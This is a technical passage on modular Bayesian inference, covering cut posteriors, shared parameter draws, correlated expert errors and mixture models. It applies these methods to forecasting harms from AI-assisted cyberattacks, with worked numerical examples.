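### The nuclear industry's rule

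Nuclear engineers identified this error decades ago and call it a failure to account for the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, and trace it to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. Engineers often estimate the failure rate of every pump or valve of one type from the same pooled records. If those records lead them to underestimate the rate for one valve, they underestimate it for every valve of that type in the plant. The correlation is in what the engineers know about the valves, so it exists even if the valves don't physically affect each other.

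Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Treating the valves' failure probabilities as independent means squaring the average, 0.0015, which gives 2.3 system failures per million demands. Adding the variance of the failure probability, to account for the valves sharing it, gives 6.0 per million, 2.7 times as many. The independent calculation understates the variance of the system's failure probability even more, by a factor of about 50.

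They also describe how this can lead analysts to discard combinations of failures they should keep. A plant model contains so many combinations that analysts discard those below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. They would discard a combination calculated at 0.6 in a billion, but multiplying it by the same correction factor of 2.7 would raise it to 1.6 in a billion, above the cutoff. An AI risk team that drops unlikely attack paths early could lose important ones in the same way.

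They fix this by drawing the failure rate once in each run of the simulation and using that value for every component that depends on it. In modular inference, **every downstream module must use the same draw of φ**. A plug-in estimate breaks this rule because it uses a fixed value instead of draws. In the three-step example, it would set φ to 0.5 and return 0.125, the same answer as treating the steps as independent.

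Teams that work separately can break the rule by accident. Suppose one team sends 10,000 draws of the number of attacks and another sends 10,000 draws of the success rate. If the draws are paired at random and multiplied, most products will combine values that came from different draws of φ. To prevent this, the owner of the capability module should number its draws of φ, and each team should return its results under the same numbers. SaferAI's simulation similarly uses one expert's estimates for all factors in a run, but it then draws the factors independently.

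The rule also matters when a forecaster adds up risks. Suppose nine scenarios have equally uncertain losses and all of the uncertainty comes from φ. Drawing φ independently for each scenario gives the correct average total but only a third of the correct standard deviation.

More evidence about φ reduces the problem. With a uniform prior and three successes in five test runs, the posterior mean of φ is 0.57. The probability that three steps all succeed is then 0.24 if they share one draw of φ and 0.19 if each step uses a separate draw. After 30 successes in 50 runs, the two probabilities differ by only 4%.

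### Cutting with three or more modules

Two-module formulas don't say what to do when a third module shares parameters with both of the others. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, by Liu and Goudie, supplies rules for any number of modules, and *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* points to it as the general approach for models with many modules. The procedure has three parts:

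1. **Build the modules.** Assign each dataset to exactly one module. From each dataset, follow the arrows in the graph backwards and collect every unknown on the way, stopping at any quantity that belongs to another module's data. The result is *self-contained*, meaning that it has everything needed for an ordinary Bayesian analysis of its own data. Modules overlap wherever they need the same unknown.
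2. **Find the order.** Module A can be the parent of module B if an arrow runs from something they share to something found only in B. Often this holds in both directions, and the modeller then chooses, normally by making the more suspect module the child. Two modules that share nothing have no order, and even the full posterior treats them separately.
3. **Estimate in that order.** Each module estimates only the unknowns that no earlier module has estimated, and takes the rest as given.

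The cut distribution is the product, over all modules, of

p(new unknowns in the module | the module's data, unknowns inherited from its ancestors)

Unknowns that no data depend on, such as next year's losses, come last, and the modeller simulates them from everything else.

In an invented AI example with three modules, φ is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, either 0.2 or 0.6. Given test results Z, φ has an 80% probability of being 0.6. The second module estimates η₁, the number of attempts per year, either 10 or 30. Successful attacks attract more criminals, so the prior probability of 30 attempts is 60% if φ is 0.6 and 20% if φ is 0.2. A survey of criminal forums, Y₁, favours 30 attempts by 2 to 1, which raises those probabilities to 75% and 33%.

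The third module uses the number of police reports, Y₂, which was six last year. Y₂ follows a Poisson distribution with mean attempts × φ × η₂, where η₂ is the share of successful attacks that victims report. The builders assign a 90% probability to η₂ = 1 and 10% to η₂ = 1/3.

Following the arrows back from the reports reaches all three unknowns. From the survey it reaches η₁ and φ, and from the tests only φ. If the forecaster trusts the tests most and the reports least, the cut distribution is

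p(φ | Z) × p(η₁ | Y₁, φ) × p(η₂ | Y₂, φ, η₁)

The table compares it with other treatments of the same data.

| Treatment | P(φ = 0.6) | P(30 attempts) | P(one-third reporting) | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then survey, then reports | 80% | 67% | 58% | 12.7 |
| Tests, then survey and reports as one module | 80% | 38% | 20% | 8.4 |
| Tests, then reports, then survey | 80% | 27% | 12% | 7.2 |
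| Full posterior | 82% | 36% | 21% | 8.4 |

The full posterior hardly changes the estimate of φ, so a forecaster who compared only the capability estimates would not notice a problem. The reports mostly affect the estimated number of attempts. Cutting feedback to φ alone, as in the second row, therefore does little, because the reports can still distort that number. In the third row the survey has no influence, because the earlier modules have already estimated every unknown it could inform. Liu and Goudie warn about a similar case, in which putting the modules in the wrong order causes a careful validation study to be ignored entirely.

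If the third module covered fraud and shared only φ with the second, neither would be the other's parent. The cut distribution would then be p(φ | Z) × p(η₁ | Y₁, φ) × p(η₂ | Y₂, φ). The two modules would still be correlated through φ, so a forecaster would have to use the same draw of φ in both.

For larger models, Liu and Goudie rank the datasets from most to least reliable and split off one module at a time. Each split leaves the terms for the other modules unchanged, so a team can refine its harm module without redoing the capability module. The ranking has to come from judgement. Five datasets can be ranked in 120 ways, and in the example, swapping two of them can nearly halve the forecast.

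### If no module can estimate φ alone

A self-contained module always gives a posterior for φ, but the data may add almost nothing to the prior. Suppose a system's ability φ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and testers are equally likely to draw out all of that ability or only a third of it. The system passes 20% of a very large number of tests. This result fits two cases equally well: an ability of 0.2 that testers drew out fully, and an ability of 0.6 of which they drew out a third. The probability that φ is 0.6 therefore stays at 50% however many tests they run.

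Now suppose that 60% of real attackers' attempts lead to a reported success, and that victims report either all successes or a third of them. Only φ = 0.6 with full reporting fits, so the full posterior gives φ = 0.6 a probability of 100%. The cut posterior keeps that probability at 50%, and in the other half of its draws neither reporting rate fits the second module's data.

Tan and colleagues, however, list this sort of difficulty, called a lack of identifiability, as one reason for cutting. Liu and Goudie describe a model that traces human salmonella infections to food sources. Its expected number of cases depends on a product of four unknowns: the amount of salmonella in each food, the share of each subtype, and two factors for how readily the food and the subtype cause illness. Many combinations give the same product. The modellers estimate the subtype shares from food samples, leave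 the amount of salmonella at its prior, and then estimate the other two factors from human cases.

This makes the calculation manageable, but the result depends on the prior. If the prior puts the amount of salmonella at half its true value, the other factors must double to fit the human cases. A forecaster who does the same with an AI capability should describe φ as an assumption and show results for several priors. Alternatively, a semi-modular posterior could use some of the second module's information, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* suggests for a sound module that has too little data on its own parameters.

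### If the modules form a loop

Liu and Goudie's rules require a graph without loops, but attackers and defenders react to each other, so each module takes the other's output as an input and neither comes first. Suppose the number of attacks criminals launch each year is 200 times the success rate, so a success rate of 0.5 attracts 100 attacks. Defenders respond, and each attack lowers the success rate by 0.002 from a starting value of 0.9. Both relationships hold at a success rate of about 0.64 and about 129 attacks a year.

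A modeller who forces an order and uses last year's 50 attacks gets a success rate of 0.8, which implies 160 attacks, about a quarter too many. The model leaves out how defenders would respond to those 160.

One solution is to give each year its own quantities, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences and the arrows run only forward in time. The framework then applies, with each year's data as a module. In the example, the yearly figures go from 160 to 116, 134 and 127, and settle near 129. But the model then has many more parameters, and the forecaster needs data from enough years to estimate how quickly each side reacts.

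### If every module is partly wrong

Liu and Goudie simulated a long chain of modules, one for each of 100 time points. The measurements at each time depended on that time's parameter and, through an assumed link, on the previous one. When they made the link wrong by 2 units in either direction, the full posterior's estimates were all too high or all too low, while estimates from a chain of 100 cut modules scattered evenly around the truth. When the link was correct, both methods were unbiased, and the full posterior's estimates had less scatter.

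This result is encouraging, but the errors evened out because each module's error depended on randomly generated covariates with an average of zero, so it was as likely to push an estimate up as down. Errors in an AI risk model may all push estimates in the same direction, for example if every team overstates how much AI helps attackers.

Suppose four factors are each 20% too high. Their product is 2.07 times the true value, and cutting between the modules leaves all four errors in place. If the forecaster has a reliable record of total losses, a full posterior would correct the total and divide the correction among the factors according to each module's stated uncertainty. If those uncertainties were equal on a logarithmic scale, every factor would come down by the right amount. If one module's uncertainty were wrongly set to zero, its factor would stay 20% too high and the other three would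 end up about 6% too low. The total would still be right, which may be all that an insurer needs, but all four factors would be wrong, which matters to a defender deciding which step to block.

Cutting is hard to justify in this situation, because no module is clearly better than the rest.

### If φ changes its meaning

Jacob and colleagues' warning about using one symbol in two modules applies directly to AI capability. A capability module usually estimates performance on a benchmark, while a misuse module requires an estimate of how useful the system is to an attacker. Touzet and colleagues note that a benchmark score probably reflects several capabilities at once, and they list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the field's priorities.

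Suppose a system passes 60% of benchmark tasks, with a standard deviation of 7 points. A field study finds that it helps real attackers succeed in 30% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If we treat both as measurements of one φ, the normal formulas from earlier give these results.

| Model | Benchmark performance | Usefulness to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One φ, full posterior | 50% | 50% |
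| One φ, cut after the benchmark | 60% | 60% |
| Two parameters with an uncertain link | 57% | 35% |

The full posterior gives a compromise that describes neither quantity. The cut keeps the benchmark estimate intact but passes it to the misuse module, where 60% is twice what the field study found. That module's other parameters then have to compensate for the gap, perhaps through a low estimate of how many people attempt attacks.

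The last row gives each module its own parameter and assumes that the difference between them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points. Each estimate now stays close to its own module's data but also draws a little on the other's. The link between the parameters is a judgement, but the modeller can state it openly, argue about it and revise it when more field studies appear. Anyone who still distrusts the misuse module can also add a cut.

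### If modules reuse data or experts

The first step in Liu and Goudie's procedure assigns each dataset to one module, but teams often use the same data twice. In the original cyberattack case, the five test runs favoured φ = 0.6 by 6.75 to 1. If the misuse team also builds these runs into its own module, a full posterior that multiplies both likelihoods has odds of 6.75², or 46 to 1. The probability of φ = 0.6 rises from 87% to 98% without any new evidence. A cut would prevent this error.

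Separating the modules wouldn't help when both inherit the same flaw. Suppose 100 attacks cause $24 million of damage: 20 cost $1 million each and 80 cost $50,000 each. An incident database misses half of the small ones, so it records 60 attacks with an average cost of $367,000. Multiplying those two figures gives $22 million, which is only 8% too low because the low count partly offsets the high average. If one team then discovers the missing attacks and corrects only the count, the estimate rises to $36.7 million, which is 53% too high. The teams would need to model the missing incidents once and correct both the count and the average.

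Experts can create the same dependence. Suppose each of nine experts has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale, so a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6. If their errors are independent, the average of the nine has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the experts have all read the same threat reports, the average has a standard deviation of 0.37. Adding more experts with the same correlation cannot bring this below 0.35.

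The effect is larger when one panel estimates two factors. If all of the panel's error applies equally to both, the 95% range for their product extends by a factor of 4.3 in either direction. A modeller who assumed independence throughout would report a factor of 1.6.

SaferAI's method of sampling one expert at a time can't represent an error that every expert shares. This is a particular concern for its five simulated experts. They are all personas played by one language model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high levels of AI capability.

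A cut doesn't remove the shared error, because the error is already in the priors and estimates before any updating. A modeller can represent it by adding a parameter for the panel's common bias, drawing it once per run, and applying it to every factor the panel estimated. Asking the panel questions with known answers, such as how many ransomware attacks occurred last year, would help the modeller estimate how large that bias tends to be.

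### Trusted and suspect cases in one dataset

Sometimes the reliable and unreliable parts of a model apply to different observations in the same dataset, and nobody knows for certain which part applies to which observation. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues, 2026) extends modular inference to this problem in *mixture models*, where each observation comes from one of several classes. All classes may share the parameter of interest, φ, but the model is trustworthy for only some of them.

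A faulty class can distort φ in two ways. Its observations influence φ directly, and its poor fit also changes which observations the model assigns to the trusted classes. The method blocks both routes:

1. Obtain each observation's class probabilities from a separate classifier, and don't let the main model revise them.
2. Draw a class for every observation from those probabilities.
3. Keep only the observations assigned to trusted classes, and compute an ordinary posterior for φ.
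4. Repeat with new draws, and average the posteriors with equal weight.

The guarantee depends on a form of calibration. Write m for the measurements that inform φ, and qₖ for the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The requirement is

E[qₖ | m] = P(class k | m)

Among observations with the same measurements, the classifier's average probability for each class must match the share of observations that belong to that class. Individual probabilities can be wrong as long as the errors average out. Autenrieth and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the method converges to the same value of φ as an analysis that uses every true label. That value is correct if the model for the trusted classes is correct.

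One simulation drew 5,000 observations from three classes that shared a mean of 0. The second class, with 40% of the observations, had a skewed error that the model did not account for. The full posterior for the mean was well away from 0. Fixing the class probabilities with a calibrated classifier moved the estimate much closer, but it still converged on about 0.11 because the skewed class still influenced the mean directly. Excluding that class as well brought the estimate to 0.

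A classifier that used only side information assigned 66% of observations to the right class, but it failed the calibration condition and gave a biased estimate of the mean. Another classifier used only the measurements, and its estimate converged on the correct value even though it was right only 55% of the time.

Autenrieth and colleagues then applied the method to simulated observations of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure the expansion of the universe. A third of the sample was other objects whose brightness drifted with distance. The method recovered the values used in the simulation with either of two classifiers, though the result was about 20% less precise with the classifier that had no side information.

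Incident records pose a similar problem when investigators can't always tell whether attackers used AI. Suppose a quarter of incidents cost $1 million and the rest cost $100,000, and that attackers used AI in 70% of the expensive ones and 30% of the cheap ones. Then 40% of incidents involved AI, and those incidents cost $494,000 on average. A classifier that gives every incident a 40% chance of involving AI has the right overall rate, but weighting incidents by its probabilities would put the average cost of AI incidents at $325,000, about a third too low. The classifier fails the condition because its probabilities are wrong at each level of cost.

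Checking the condition requires a representative set of incidents with known labels. Investigators probably examine expensive attacks more thoroughly, so the labelled cases are unlikely to be representative. Autenrieth and colleagues leave that problem to future work.
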